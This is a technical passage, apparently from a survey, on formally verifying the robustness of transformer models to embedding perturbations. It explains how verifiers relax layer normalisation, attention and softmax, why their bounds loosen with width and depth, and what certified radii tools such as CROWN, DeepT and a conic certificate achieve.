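A lower bound on the variance is easy to obtain when the input set is a ball. Suppose the original vector has standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ and the perturbation has length at most $\epsilon$. The standard deviation is the length of the centred vector divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and subtracting the mean never lengthens a vector, so the perturbed vector's standard deviation stays within $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$ of $\bar\sigma$.

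Bounding the squares one at a time gives a much weaker result. Ataei uses the variance as the simplest example of what this costs. Expanding it gives

$$\sigma^2 = \bar\sigma^2 + \frac{2}{d}\,(P\bar z)^\top u + \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert P u \rVert^2 .$$

The middle term is linear and causes no error. The last term is second-order and is at most $\epsilon^2/d$ over the ball. Any perturbation with mean zero and length $\epsilon$ attains this maximum.

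Now consider the entries of $Pu$ separately. Each row of $P$ has squared length $1 - 1/d$, so a single entry can reach $\epsilon\sqrt{1 - 1/d}$ in either direction. A straight line that lies above its square at both ends of this range must also be at least $\epsilon^2(1 - 1/d)$ in the middle, whatever its slope. Adding the $d$ lines and dividing by $d$ gives

$$\frac{1}{d} \cdot d \cdot \epsilon^2\Big(1 - \frac{1}{d}\Big) = \frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{d} .$$

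This is $d - 1$ times the true maximum, or 767 times for GPT-2 small. The sum applies the whole perturbation to every entry at once, whereas a real perturbation is divided among the entries.

The factor applies only to the second-order term, so how much it matters in practice depends on the radius $\epsilon$. The linear term adds at most $2\epsilon\bar\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ to the variance. When $d = 768$, the inflated second-order term exceeds this once $\epsilon$ is more than about 0.26% of the length of the centred vector.

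Suppose half of the 768 entries are 1 and the other half are −1, so the standard deviation is 1 and the vector's length is 27.7. Let $\epsilon = 1.1$, which is about 4% of that length. The true variance stays between 0.92 and 1.08, but chords on the individual squares give an upper bound of 2.29. Every entry can cross zero at this radius, so requiring each lower line to be nonnegative gives a lower bound of exactly zero. That bound allows the reciprocal of the standard deviation to be as large as 316, although its true value never exceeds 1.05.

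A different choice of tangents would avoid this failure. If the verifier takes each tangent at the entry's original value and requires only their average to be positive, the lower bound on the variance is 0.921, close to the true minimum of 0.922. Some of the individual lines fall below zero, but a perturbation of length 1.1 cannot lower them all that far at once. So at least part of the difficulty comes from how verifiers relax normalisation, not from the operation itself. The upper bound has no such simple fix as long as the verifier treats the squares separately, although the argument from lengths gives the exact range for a ball. After the first layer, the verifier has only bounds on the individual entries instead of a ball, and neither method is then guaranteed to be tight.

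### Dropping the division

Shi and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments by training transformers whose normalisation subtracts the mean and applies the learned scale and shift, but does not divide by the standard deviation. This variant is linear. The certified distance of 0.48 for their one-layer Yelp classifier is for a model with this variant, not one with standard normalisation.

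They attribute this to the zero lower bound on the squares, which affects more entries as the perturbation grows. To measure the effect, they also trained models with standard normalisation and with none. For each test sentence, they calculated how far one word's embedding can provably move without changing the classification, and how far it is from the nearest real word that does change it. The table gives the first distance as a percentage of the second, using Euclidean distance and averaging over ten sentences per model. SST is a set of labelled sentences from film reviews.

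| Model | Standard normalisation | Centring without division | No normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, one layer | 0.13% | 48% | 49% |
| Yelp, two layers | 0.016% | 14% | 15% |
| SST, one layer | 0.082% | 69% | 71% |
| SST, two layers | 0.017% | 50% | 50% |

The division reduced the percentage by a factor of about 370 on the one-layer Yelp model and almost 900 on the two-layer model. Removing the division barely changed accuracy, which fell from 91.7% to 91.5% and from 92.0% to 91.5% on the two Yelp models, and rose from 83.0% to 83.2% and from 82.5% to 83.5% on the two SST models.

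The percentages are a fairer comparison than the distances. These models normalise the embeddings first, so standard normalisation removes most of the effect of an embedding's length, and the embeddings of different models can have different scales. On the one-layer Yelp model with standard normalisation, the nearest word that changed the classification was 15.4 away on average, compared with 1.0 on the model without the division.

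Part of the fall in the percentages could reflect real sensitivity in the models with standard normalisation rather than loose bounds. The search for label-changing words covers only real words, and a vector that belongs to no word may change the classification at a much shorter distance. Still, a factor of several hundred is hard to explain without very loose bounds, and the zero lower bound on the variance is a plausible cause. All the models were small, with at most two layers in this comparison and 256 entries per token.

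Later work has concentrated on attention. Liu and colleagues mainly relax self-attention and leave the other functions to an appendix. The test models for Vertex-CROWN had no layer normalisation. In his tests of single heads, Ataei perturbs the vectors after normalisation, so those certificates cover changes to a head's normalised inputs but not to the vectors before normalisation.

His tests of whole blocks do include layer normalisation, which matters less there than the results of Shi and colleagues might suggest. Normalisation and all other operations outside the feed-forward units and the products of attention weights and values together accounted for at most 21% of the predicted looseness. The radii were no more than 0.2% of a token's length. At that size the standard deviation barely changes, and even a large relative error in the variance's second-order term is a small absolute error.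 In the sentiment classifiers, normalisation loosens the bounds at radii that are larger relative to the spread of the entries, where the lower bound on the variance collapses. Together, the two findings suggest that normalisation can go from a minor source of error to the dominant one as the input set grows.

### Freezing the scale

The analyst can also remove the division without changing the trained model, by running the model once on the original input, recording the standard deviation, and using that number for every other input in the set. Normalisation then becomes linear. One of the specifications in Ataei's framework, which concerns a head's direct contribution to the difference between two words' scores, freezes the scale of the final normalisation in this way.

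The resulting bound is proven for the frozen model but may not hold for the original. An example is the vector $(1, -1, s, -s)$, with $s$ in [0, 1] and an original value of $s = 1$. Its mean is always zero and its variance is $(1 + s^2)/2$. With the scale frozen at its original value of 1, the first output is 1 for every $s$, so a verifier would conclude that it never exceeds 1.2. In the original model, the variance falls to 0.5 at $s = 0$, and the output rises to 1.41. This problem does not affect the models that Shi and colleagues verified, which were trained and run without the division.

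The scale can be dropped safely only in the final normalisation, just before a language model computes a score for each word in its vocabulary. Leaving aside the shift $\beta$, dividing by the standard deviation scales all these scores by the same positive factor, so it cannot change which word scores highest. It does change the size of the differences between scores, and therefore the size of any single head's contribution. Earlier in the network, it also changes the vectors that enter the next attention layer or feed-forward block, where its effect no longer cancels.

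To turn a result computed with a frozen scale into a proof, the verifier has to bound the scale over the whole input set. If the standard deviation can fall by at most 4%, a head's contribution that the frozen calculation limits to 0.5 can reach at most about 0.52. Justifying the 4% takes work because the standard deviation at the final normalisation depends on everything the earlier layers add to the vector. The verifier must first propagate bounds through all of those layers, including their own normalisations.

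## How errors grow with width, sequence length and depth

The error of a single relaxation is often small. But a transformer contains thousands or even billions of relaxed operations, and a verifier that treats them separately has to add or multiply their errors.

### Width and the sum of separate maxima

Linear bounds are exact for linear functions, so their errors come from curvature. For example, the function $x^2 + y^2$ has a maximum of 1 on the disc of radius 1 around the origin. As with the squares in the variance, a straight line above $x^2$ must be at least 1 in the middle of the range, and so must a line above $y^2$. The two lines therefore add up to at least 2 at the centre of the disc. The verifier has added the largest value of $x^2$ to the largest of $y^2$, although no point of the disc has both.

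Ataei proves this in general. He considers the second-order part of a function, which is what remains after subtracting its value and its linear change at the original input. Suppose each operation $o$ takes one number, which changes by $g_o^\top u$ when the input moves by $u$, and has a constant curvature $\kappa_o \ge 0$, weighted by the operation's effect on the output. The second-order part is then

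$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top Q\,u, \qquad Q = \sum_o \kappa_o\, g_o g_o^\top .$$

Over a ball of radius $\epsilon$, its true maximum is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}(Q)$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. Any method that bounds one operation at a time returns at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q$, and the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,Q$ is the sum of all the eigenvalues. The overestimate is therefore at least

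$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,Q}{\lambda_{\max}(Q)},$$

which Ataei calls the effective rank. It is 1 if all the curvature lies in one direction, and it equals the number of directions if the curvature is the same in each. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 1.5, and the disc example gives 2. The factor of 767 for the variance in layer normalisation is an extreme case of the same effect. A wider layer has more directions over which curvature can spread, although a trained model may use only some of them.

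For a single layer of operations, this lower limit does not depend on the slopes of the linear bounds, so tuning the slopes cannot remove it. For operations that feed into one another, Ataei proves that the limit's leading term does not depend on the slopes either, provided they approach the true derivatives as the ball shrinks. In his tests on attention heads, running α-CROWN's tuning for 20 to 500 steps changed its median gap, relative to his own method's, by less than 0.1%.

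### Longer sequences

An attention head computes $n^2$ scores for $n$ tokens, or $n(n+1)/2$ if each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of scores. At GPT-2 small's maximum length of 1,024 tokens, each head computes 524,800 scores, and each score is a sum of 64 products. Across all 144 heads, a verifier must relax about 4.8 billion products before the softmax.

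Without a mask, moving one token directly changes $2n - 1$ scores, made up of the $n$ in its own row, where it is the query, and one in every other row, where it is a key. But each attention weight depends on all the scores in its row, so all $n^2$ weights can change. Every position then varies in the next layer. If all 1,024 tokens vary at the input, 786,432 entries vary. Bounding each entry after the first layer by linear functions of all these input entries would take about 620 billion coefficients for the lower bounds and the same number for the upper bounds.

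Ataei's bound on how far the softmax weights can move depends on the widths of the score intervals, not on the number of tokens, so a longer sequence does not by itself loosen the bound.

In the synthetic test by Rezazadeh and Davoodi, roughly three quarters of the fall in the certified bound between 4 and 128 tokens came from smaller margins in the test cases, and the rest came from looser verification. The average margin under the best attack they found fell from about 0.254 to 0.011, while the average distance between that margin and the certified bound grew only from 0.456 to 0.543. Their exact softmax bound certified 18.0% of trials with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32 or more. A reader could easily mistake this decline for a large loosening of the verification.

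### Depth

Each layer receives the previous layer's bounds, including their errors. Suppose every layer makes its output range three times too wide, and the next layer passes this excess on in full. The range is then nine times too wide after two layers and $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ times too wide after twelve. If the model's true output could change by only 0.001, the bound would allow a change of about 531.

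This calculation can be too optimistic because the relaxation error of a curved operation grows with the square of the range. A range that is three times too wide makes this error about nine times too large in the next layer. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a residual connection passes its input on without new error. If a layer's own contribution has a tenth of the range of its input, tripling that contribution widens the sum from 1.1 to 1.3 times the input's range. That is a factor of 1.18, or about 7 over twelve layers. Layer normalisation also caps the size of its outputs, but a bound that has reached the cap is usually too wide to prove anything.

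For plain intervals, errors grow with depth even when no operation is curved. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the exact range of a stack of linear layers with the range that intervals give layer by layer. If every input entry moves by up to $\epsilon$, the half-widths of the output ranges are the row sums of these two matrices, times $\epsilon$:

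$$\big|W_L \cdots W_2 W_1\big| \quad \text{(exact)}, \qquad |W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1| \quad \text{(layer by layer)} .$$

The exact output range of a linear network is found by multiplying the weight matrices first, which lets positive and negative terms cancel. Layer-by-layer interval bounds lose this cancellation because they take the absolute value of every entry before multiplying. For example, let each layer map $(x, y)$ to $(x + y,\; x - y)$, and let each input move by at most $\epsilon$. Two layers return $(2x, 2y)$, so each output moves by at most $2\epsilon$, but intervals allow $4\epsilon$. After twelve layers the intervals are 64 times too wide. Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the exact range to the interval range falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. CROWN would be exact on such a network because its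 linear bounds preserve the cancellation, so its errors in a transformer come from the nonlinear operations.

Lipschitz bounds for a whole transformer can become extremely large as the constants of its components compound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained models without layer normalisation, limited the size of the weight matrices throughout training, and calculated a bound for each model by adding and multiplying its components' constants. A model with 145 million parameters could keep this bound below 10, but it predicted only 21.2% of tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary baseline, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Such small activations on ordinary text suggest that the bound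 is far above the model's real sensitivity, though they do not prove that the model is insensitive to every perturbation.

### Why splitting is not enough

Splitting ranges reduces relaxation error quickly in a few dimensions, but in a wide model each split usually affects only a small part of the total. Suppose the 768 entries of a GPT-2 token vary independently and contribute equally to the second-order excess. Halving the range of one entry doubles the number of pieces and cuts that entry's contribution to a quarter, which removes about 0.1% of the total. Removing half of the excess requires halving the ranges of 512 entries, which produces about $10^{154}$ pieces. Halving all 768 ranges produces about $10^{231}$.

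In practice, verifiers rarely need to examine every piece. *Reluplex* needed fewer splits because splitting some ReLUs fixed the phases of others. Curved operations have no phases to fix, so they don't allow this saving in the same form. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends splitting to such operations by dividing the ranges of intermediate quantities, but each division still creates new subproblems. On small attention blocks, Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured 268 to 395 seconds per case for a verifier that splits, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 seconds for Vertex-CROWN.

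Word substitutions avoid continuous ranges, but there are soon too many inputs to run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, replacing one token of a twenty-token sentence gives a million variants, which a computer can check one by one. Replacing any two gives about 475 billion, which would take 15 years at a thousand runs per second. If all twenty can change, there are about $10^{94}$ sentences. Ataei's exact method for listed words would still be feasible for a single head in the first layer, where it needs only about 48 billion scores. A ball that contains the embeddings of the whole vocabulary would probably need a radius comparable to the length of an embedding, which is far too large for current bounds.

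### Bounding a head's operations together

Ataei's remedy is to relax a whole head at once and keep the products of its quantities as variables. Collect the perturbations $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of all tokens and the attention weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in one long vector $\xi$. For an actual input, all products of two entries of $\xi$ form the matrix $Y = \xi\xi^\top$. The relaxation treats $\xi$ and $Y$ as separate unknowns and requires that the moment matrix

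$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \xi^\top \\ \xi & Y \end{pmatrix}$$

be positive semidefinite, which means that it has no negative eigenvalue. The moment matrix of an actual input also has rank one, but this condition is not convex, so the relaxation drops it. As a result, $X$ can describe averages over several inputs as well as a single one. These averages are one source of the impossible behaviours that the relaxation allows.

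In these variables, both kinds of product in attention become linear. A score contains products of query and key perturbations, and a head's output contains products of attention weights and token perturbations. All of them are entries of $Y$. CROWN replaces each product with a plane in its two factors and then treats the error of that plane as independent of all the others. The moment matrix keeps several connections that this procedure loses:

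- If a token moves within a ball of radius $\epsilon$, the squares of its entries add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. In the disc example, this single limit gives the correct maximum of 1.
- The attention weights add up to one, and so do their products with any given perturbation once that perturbation is factored out. Raising one weight therefore takes attention away from other tokens.
- The link between a token's attention weight and its value stays in $Y$, so the certificate cannot freely combine the highest weight with the highest value.

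The softmax is expressed in terms of $t_j$, the logarithm of each weight $a_j$, as in the bounds of Wei and colleagues. A convex constraint called the exponential cone imposes $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ exactly, and a chord of the exponential curve gives an upper bound on $a_j$. If $t_j$ has a range of width $w$, the chord's error is at most $w^2/8$ times the largest possible weight. This error can raise the bound on the head's output only through tokens whose values can exceed that output, so errors on low-value tokens have little effect.

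Ataei proves that the gap of this certificate grows at most with the square of the perturbation radius. The chord's error is of this order because $w$ is roughly proportional to a small radius. The other errors come from averages over several inputs, in which a weight and a perturbation can appear more strongly correlated than they are for any single input. Positive semidefiniteness limits this correlation by the spread of the two quantities. The relaxation limits the spread of each weight by requiring

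$$(a_j - a_j^-)(a_j^+ - a_j) \ge 0,$$

written out in the entries of $X$. When Ataei replaced this with a weaker constraint on synthetic heads, the gap became almost proportional to the radius itself.

The certificate is slow to compute. After Ataei reduced each token from 768 entries to the 192 directions that its query, key and value can depend on, the median solution times on GPT-2 small were 22, 115 and 382 seconds for 5, 9 and 13 tokens, using four processor threads. With 5 tokens, CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. At 1,024 tokens, the certificate's matrix would have almost 200,000 rows. A smaller relaxation keeps the same theoretical guarantee and grows only linearly with the number of tokens, but Ataei did not measure how much accuracy it loses in practice.

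Rounding is again a concern. For 230 of the 60,154 problems in a preliminary run, the solver's supposed upper bound was lower than a value that an actual input attained. Ataei therefore recalculates each bound with a formula that holds even when the solver's answer is only approximate, and adds an allowance for rounding errors. He acknowledges that this allowance, though generous, is not a proof in interval arithmetic.

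### Tests on GPT-2 small

The main tests use the same 144 heads and five prompts, of 19 to 22 tokens each, as the fixed-query comparison described earlier. In these tests, every normalised token vector a head reads, including the query, can move within a ball whose radius is 0.1% to 2% of the vector's length. The specification concerns the component of the head's output along its original output, and the researcher compares each certificate with the largest value found by a search.

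For queries at the fifth token, the median gap grew as the radius to the power 2.04, so doubling the radius roughly quadrupled the gap, while the output's actual range only doubled. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of that range.

| Radius, relative to token length | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate | Median ratio, CROWN to conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% | 7.8 |
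| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% | 8.6 |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% | 11.8 |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% | 22 |

With the query fixed, CROWN's gap was 4.4 to 4.7 times as large as the conic certificate's. It also grew approximately with the square of the radius, so the two methods differ mainly in the size of the error in this setting, not in how fast it grows. Across both settings, CROWN's gap was typically four to twenty times as large, and the conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 cases.

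Trained heads react strongly to small perturbations. Ataei measures this by how widely the logarithm of an attention weight can range, using the token with the widest range. On synthetic heads, all the methods he tested were loose when this range was between 1 and 8, where several tokens compete for attention. At a perturbation radius of 1% of the length of a token's vector, 94% of the GPT-2 cases fell in this band. The median range was 2.65, which means that in the median case the upper bound on the least certain weight was about 14 times its lower bound. Staying below the band requires perturbations of less than about 0.4% of the vector's length, and replacing a word would normally move its vector much further.

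Within the band, the conic certificate is less precise but still somewhat useful. Over queries at the fifth, ninth and thirteenth tokens, its median gap at a 1% radius was 13.5% of the output's range, and the gap was within 10% in 37% of cases. Splitting also helped, because Ataei split the ranges of the scores, one per token, rather than the hundreds of entries in each token. On one prompt, with queries at the fifth token and up to 24 solver runs per head, the median distance between the certificate and the best value found fell from 8.7% to 2.0% of the range. But when the query varies, splitting the scores cannot remove the error from the product of the query and key perturbations.

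### From one head to a block

The final experiments test whether the sum of separate maxima explains why CROWN's bounds are loose over a whole block, including attention, the feed-forward network and layer normalisation. Ataei perturbs one token at the input of a block and tracks the second-order part of the change to a head in the next block. The 132 cases cover four pairs of neighbouring blocks, with perturbation radii of 0.05% to 0.2% of the length of the token's vector.

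He fixed his predictions before running the calculations. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted sum of separate maxima, so the theory accounts for most of its looseness. Over all cases, that sum was a median of 140 times the joint maximum (range 33 to 722). The median effective rank was 11, and another factor of about 14 arose because terms of opposite sign did not cancel and the two factors of a product did not reach their extremes for the same perturbation.

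These figures apply only to the second-order part, so raising 140 to the twelfth power would not give the error of a twelve-block model. If the second-order part is 0.1% of the linear change, overestimating it by a factor of 140 adds an error of 14%. At ten times the radius, its share rises to about 1% and the error to 140%. This helps explain why bounds that work for very small perturbations can fail for somewhat larger ones.

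Ataei's conic certificate covers one head, continuous perturbations and a specification that is linear in the head's output. He did not apply it to the blocks, and he lists certification through depth as the first direction for further work. Certificates for all 144 heads would not together certify GPT-2 small, because each holds only if the tokens its head reads stay within a given ball. A proof for the model would also have to show that the earlier blocks keep them there.

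## Verifiers for unmodified transformers

Several verifiers carry bounds through a whole transformer, from the input vectors to the final classification. Most of them compute a certified radius, the largest distance by which the embedding of one or two words can move while the classification provably stays the same. They find this radius by binary search, which took Huang and colleagues about 15 checks for each word position. The researchers all left attention unchanged, but most simplified layer normalisation first, so the models are not entirely unmodified.

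### Forward and backward bounds

Shi and colleagues built the first robustness verifier for transformers. They used the fixed planes described earlier to handle cross-nonlinearity, the products of quantities that both vary. They also identified cross-position dependency, which means that each position's output depends on every position's input. This mainly increases the time and memory that verification needs, so they combined two ways of propagating bounds.

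Backward propagation starts from the quantity of interest and rewrites it in terms of earlier quantities until only the input is left. Forward propagation starts at the input and bounds every quantity above and below by linear functions of the perturbed embeddings. It is faster but gives looser bounds. Suppose $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in [−1, 1], two later quantities $u$ and $v$ both copy $h$, and the output is $u - v$, which is always zero. Forward propagation gives $0 \le u \le (x+1)/2$ and the same bounds for $v$, so its upper bound on $u - v$ is $(x+1)/2$, which can reach 1. Backward propagation first replaces $u$ and $v$ by $h$, so the two terms cancel before the ReLU is relaxed and the bound is exactly zero.

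Backward propagation through attention takes a lot of computation because the verifier needs separate coefficients for every pair of positions. With $n$ tokens and $m$ steps in the model, the number of coefficient matrices grows as $m^2 n^2$. Shi and colleagues therefore use forward bounds inside attention and backward bounds everywhere else. When a backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses the stored forward bounds to go directly to the input. This reduces the growth to $m^2 n$, or up to about 32 times fewer matrices for a sentence of 32 tokens. The reduction depends on perturbing only a few words, because every stored bound is a function of all the perturbed embeddings.

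The table compares the three procedures on models with a quarter of their usual width. It gives each procedure's computation time and average certified radius, measured in Euclidean distance, when one word's embedding is perturbed.

| Procedure | Yelp radius | Yelp time | SST radius | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
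| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

On the full-width models, the certified radius fell from 0.483 with one layer to 0.072 with three on Yelp, and from 0.454 to 0.173 on SST. The distance to the nearest word that changes the label stayed about the same, at roughly 1.0 to 1.1 on Yelp and 0.6 to 0.7 on SST. With three layers, the certified radius was therefore 7% of that distance on Yelp and 29% on SST. Plain intervals certified a radius of less than one billionth on the three-layer Yelp model. Perturbing two words at once, in sentences of up to 16 tokens, roughly halved the three-layer radii, to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST.

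Shi and colleagues did not attempt large pretrained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly. They found that loose bounds could still be used to rank words by importance. In each of 100 SST sentences, they picked the word with the largest certified radius relative to the length of its embedding. If the certificate is informative, this word should matter least to the classification. Human annotators had rated these words at 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 2 (strongly positive or negative). Words chosen because the model's gradient was smallest averaged 0.40.

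### Zonotopes for dot products

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert et al., 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes to represent the possible values of the network's quantities. In a zonotope, each quantity is a central value plus multiples of noise symbols, which range between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same part of the input share symbols, so DeepT can track how they vary together.

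Take a query entry $3 + 0.1\varepsilon_1$ and a key entry $2 + 0.1\varepsilon_2$. Their product is

$$6 + 0.2\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.3\,\varepsilon_2 + 0.01\,\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2 .$$

DeepT keeps the first three terms exactly and replaces the last one with $0.01\,\varepsilon_3$, where $\varepsilon_3$ is a new symbol. For a single product of independent factors, this gives the same bounds as an equal mixture of the two McCormick planes.

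The advantage appears in dot products, which add up many such terms. DeepT has a fast variant, which bounds the leftover products from the overall size of their coefficients, and a precise variant, which first collects the coefficient of every pair of symbols. In the earlier example with the query $(t, t)$ and the key $(r, -r)$, the precise variant gives $tr$ the coefficient $1 - 1 = 0$ and so proves that the score is always zero. Bounding the two products with separate planes cannot prove this. The precise variant also uses the fact that $\varepsilon^2$ lies between 0 and 1, which helps when a token attends to itself. However, it requires much more computation, because a thousand symbols form about half a million pairs.

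Ordinary zonotopes suit boxes, in which every entry varies independently. To represent a Euclidean ball without enclosing it in a box, DeepT adds a second group of symbols whose joint Euclidean norm is at most 1. Every relaxed operation creates new symbols, so DeepT periodically merges the least influential ones to limit their number. It also enforces the constraint that attention weights sum to 1. Wei and colleagues point out that the verifier of Shi and colleagues does not use this constraint.

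Bonaert and colleagues tested models of up to twelve layers, mainly with the simplified normalisation, and reported average radii up to 28 times as large as those of the earlier verifier. Huang and colleagues nevertheless judge that DeepT does not verify more than backward propagation does, and that its main advantage is efficiency. Both assessments can be right if the 28-fold gain is over the combined procedure, whose forward steps probably lose more precision the deeper the model is. A fully backward pass avoids that loss but takes much longer.

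### Choosing better planes

Later work kept the linear bounds but tried to choose better ones. In *GaLileo*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier linear relaxations of the softmax ignored how its inputs depend on each other. GaLileo bounds the softmax with a plane in all its scores at once, rather than bounding the exponentials, the sum and the division in turn. On sentiment classifiers for SST and Yelp, it certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as the combined procedure of Shi and colleagues, in similar time.

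Liu and colleagues worked on the products instead. Each product has two upper McCormick planes, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and the tightest upper bound is the smaller of the two at every point. That bound has a crease in the middle, and propagating it through thousands of products would produce an exponential number of cases. They rewrite it with a ReLU:

$$\min(U_1, U_2) = U_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(U_1 - U_2).$$

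The ReLU exists only in the verifier, and the model does not change. Its purpose is to bring in the methods that researchers have developed for relaxing ReLUs. Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, which gives the linear upper bound

$$(1-\alpha)\,U_1 + \alpha\,U_2 .$$

Huang and colleagues obtained the same family of mixtures by a different argument, so the two verifiers differ mainly in how they choose $\alpha$ and in the models they were applied to.

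One version by Liu and colleagues uses a rule from ReLU verification. Based on the range of $U_1 - U_2$, it selects the plane that leaves the smaller area between the ReLU and its bounds. But if the verifier computes this range from the query and key intervals alone, as in the published formula, the range always runs from $-w$ to $w$, where $w$ is the product of the two interval widths. The two areas are then equal, so the rule favours neither plane. This agrees with the finding that both planes have the same average gap. The rule nevertheless certified up to 1.8 times the baseline radius on six-layer models, so the implementation presumably computes tighter ranges or breaks ties in a way that helps by chance. The rule did worse than the baseline in some cases on six-layer Yelp models and on TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT.

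The other version adjusts all the values of $\alpha$ by gradient descent to raise the certified margin, and stops as soon as the margin is positive. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten models with 140 tasks each. In each task one word's vector could change, and they measured the distance as the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. The gain over the fixed planes grew with depth. It was small or absent for one layer, but in the best cases it reached a factor of 3.6 for six layers and about 2.7 for TinyBERT. The tuning starts from random values, so it can begin far below the baseline. In one example it needed about 600 steps to overtake the baseline, and in another, after about 800 steps, it proved a property that the baseline could not.

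Huang and colleagues start close to the fixed planes instead. Their tuned mixtures increased the average radius on the three-layer SST model from 0.2706 to 0.2786, about 3%, compared with 9% on Yelp. They also tried planes that touch a curved bound on the product. These helped on most deeper models, but on the one-layer SST model they reduced the average radius from 0.4657 with the fixed planes to 0.4306.

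Radii from different papers are hard to compare. With planes from the earlier verifier, Huang and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.1300 on their three-layer Yelp model, while Shi and colleagues had reported 0.072 for a model of the same depth and width. The two papers used separately trained models and different test sentences. These differences alone may affect the radius far more than tuning, which increased it by 9%.

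### Running time

Verification takes much longer than running the model, partly because standard software performs the necessary calculations inefficiently. To compute an upper bound on a weighted sum, the verifier needs the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. The usual implementation splits the weight matrix into a positive and a negative part, each about half zeros, and reads the same data from memory several times.

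In *Faith*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) present GPU code that computes both bounds together. It produces the same bounds as Shi and colleagues' implementation, 2.1 to 3.4 times faster. On SST sentences, which average 25 tokens, the time fell from 9.1 to 4 seconds for a one-layer model and from 37 to 15.4 seconds for a six-layer model, both with a width of 128. Feng and colleagues consider this practical. A speed-up of this size would offset only a small part of the time added by tuning, which made Liu and colleagues' verifier 34 to 97 times slower than its baseline.

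Liu and colleagues expect their method to scale to more complex models because this ratio does not grow with depth. But the baseline's running time does grow with depth. On SST, it rose from 0.06 seconds for one layer to 11.38 seconds for six, while the tuned version's time rose from 5.77 to 973.5 seconds. Both times grew roughly with the cube of the depth. If that trend continued, the tuned version would take about two hours per task on a twelve-layer model of the same width.

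The table compares the largest models from the studies that tuned or fixed planes for products. The weight counts are calculated from the stated layer sizes and exclude the embeddings. In every row, one word's embedding varies.

| Verifier | Largest models | Weights in the layers | Certified result | Time | Does normalisation divide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 3 layers, width 256 | 1.6 million | Average radius 0.072 (Yelp), 0.173 (SST) | About 25 s on narrower models | No |
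| Huang and colleagues | 3 layers, width 256 | 1.6 million | Average radius 0.1415 (Yelp), 0.2786 (SST) | Up to 100 s per radius checked | Not specified |
| Liu and colleagues, tuned | 6 layers, width 512 | 9.4 million | Up to 3.6 times the baseline radius | 673 s (Yelp), 974 s (SST) | No |
| Liu and colleagues, tuned | TinyBERT, 4 layers, width 312 | 4.5 million | Up to about 2.7 times the baseline radius | 175 s (Yelp), 281 s (SST) | Not specified |

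Shi and colleagues lost a factor of several hundred when they kept standard layer normalisation, and none of the later gains in the table comes close to offsetting that loss.

### Splitting and the vision-transformer benchmark

All these methods stop without an answer when the bound is too weak. GenBaB, the system from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, continues by splitting the range of an intermediate quantity and bounding each part separately. It has to choose which of many thousands of quantities to split, and at what value.

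GenBaB chooses which quantity to split by estimating how much each candidate split would improve the final bound. A full recalculation for every candidate would take too long, so it recomputes only the relaxation next to the split and reuses its existing linear bounds for the rest of the network. It chooses the value at which to split by looking up a point that it has optimised in advance for that type of function and range. The midpoint is often a poor choice for a curved function. If a score lies in [−4, 4], splitting its exponential at 0 leaves a chord error of up to 22 on the right-hand piece, whereas splitting at 2 reduces the largest error on either piece to 11. For the products in attention, the verifier can split the range of either factor.

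GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2023 and 2024. The competition runs different tools on the same networks with the same time limits. Most of the benchmarks are other kinds of networks, so winning is weak evidence of how well a tool handles transformers. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark with two vision transformers. These models classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, cutting each one into 4 or 16 square patches that they treat as tokens. The specification requires the label to stay the same when every colour value of every pixel changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

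The team kept these models small, with two or three layers, three attention heads and fewer than 80,000 parameters each, so that verifiers would have a chance of verifying them. The models use batch normalisation, which adds no relaxation error, instead of layer normalisation. The benchmark therefore tests how verifiers handle attention, but a good score would not show that they can handle a standard transformer layer.

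### The largest models

The six-layer models of Liu and colleagues are the largest of these systems, with about 9.4 million weights in their layers. GPT-2 small has about 85 million. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as the six-layer models.

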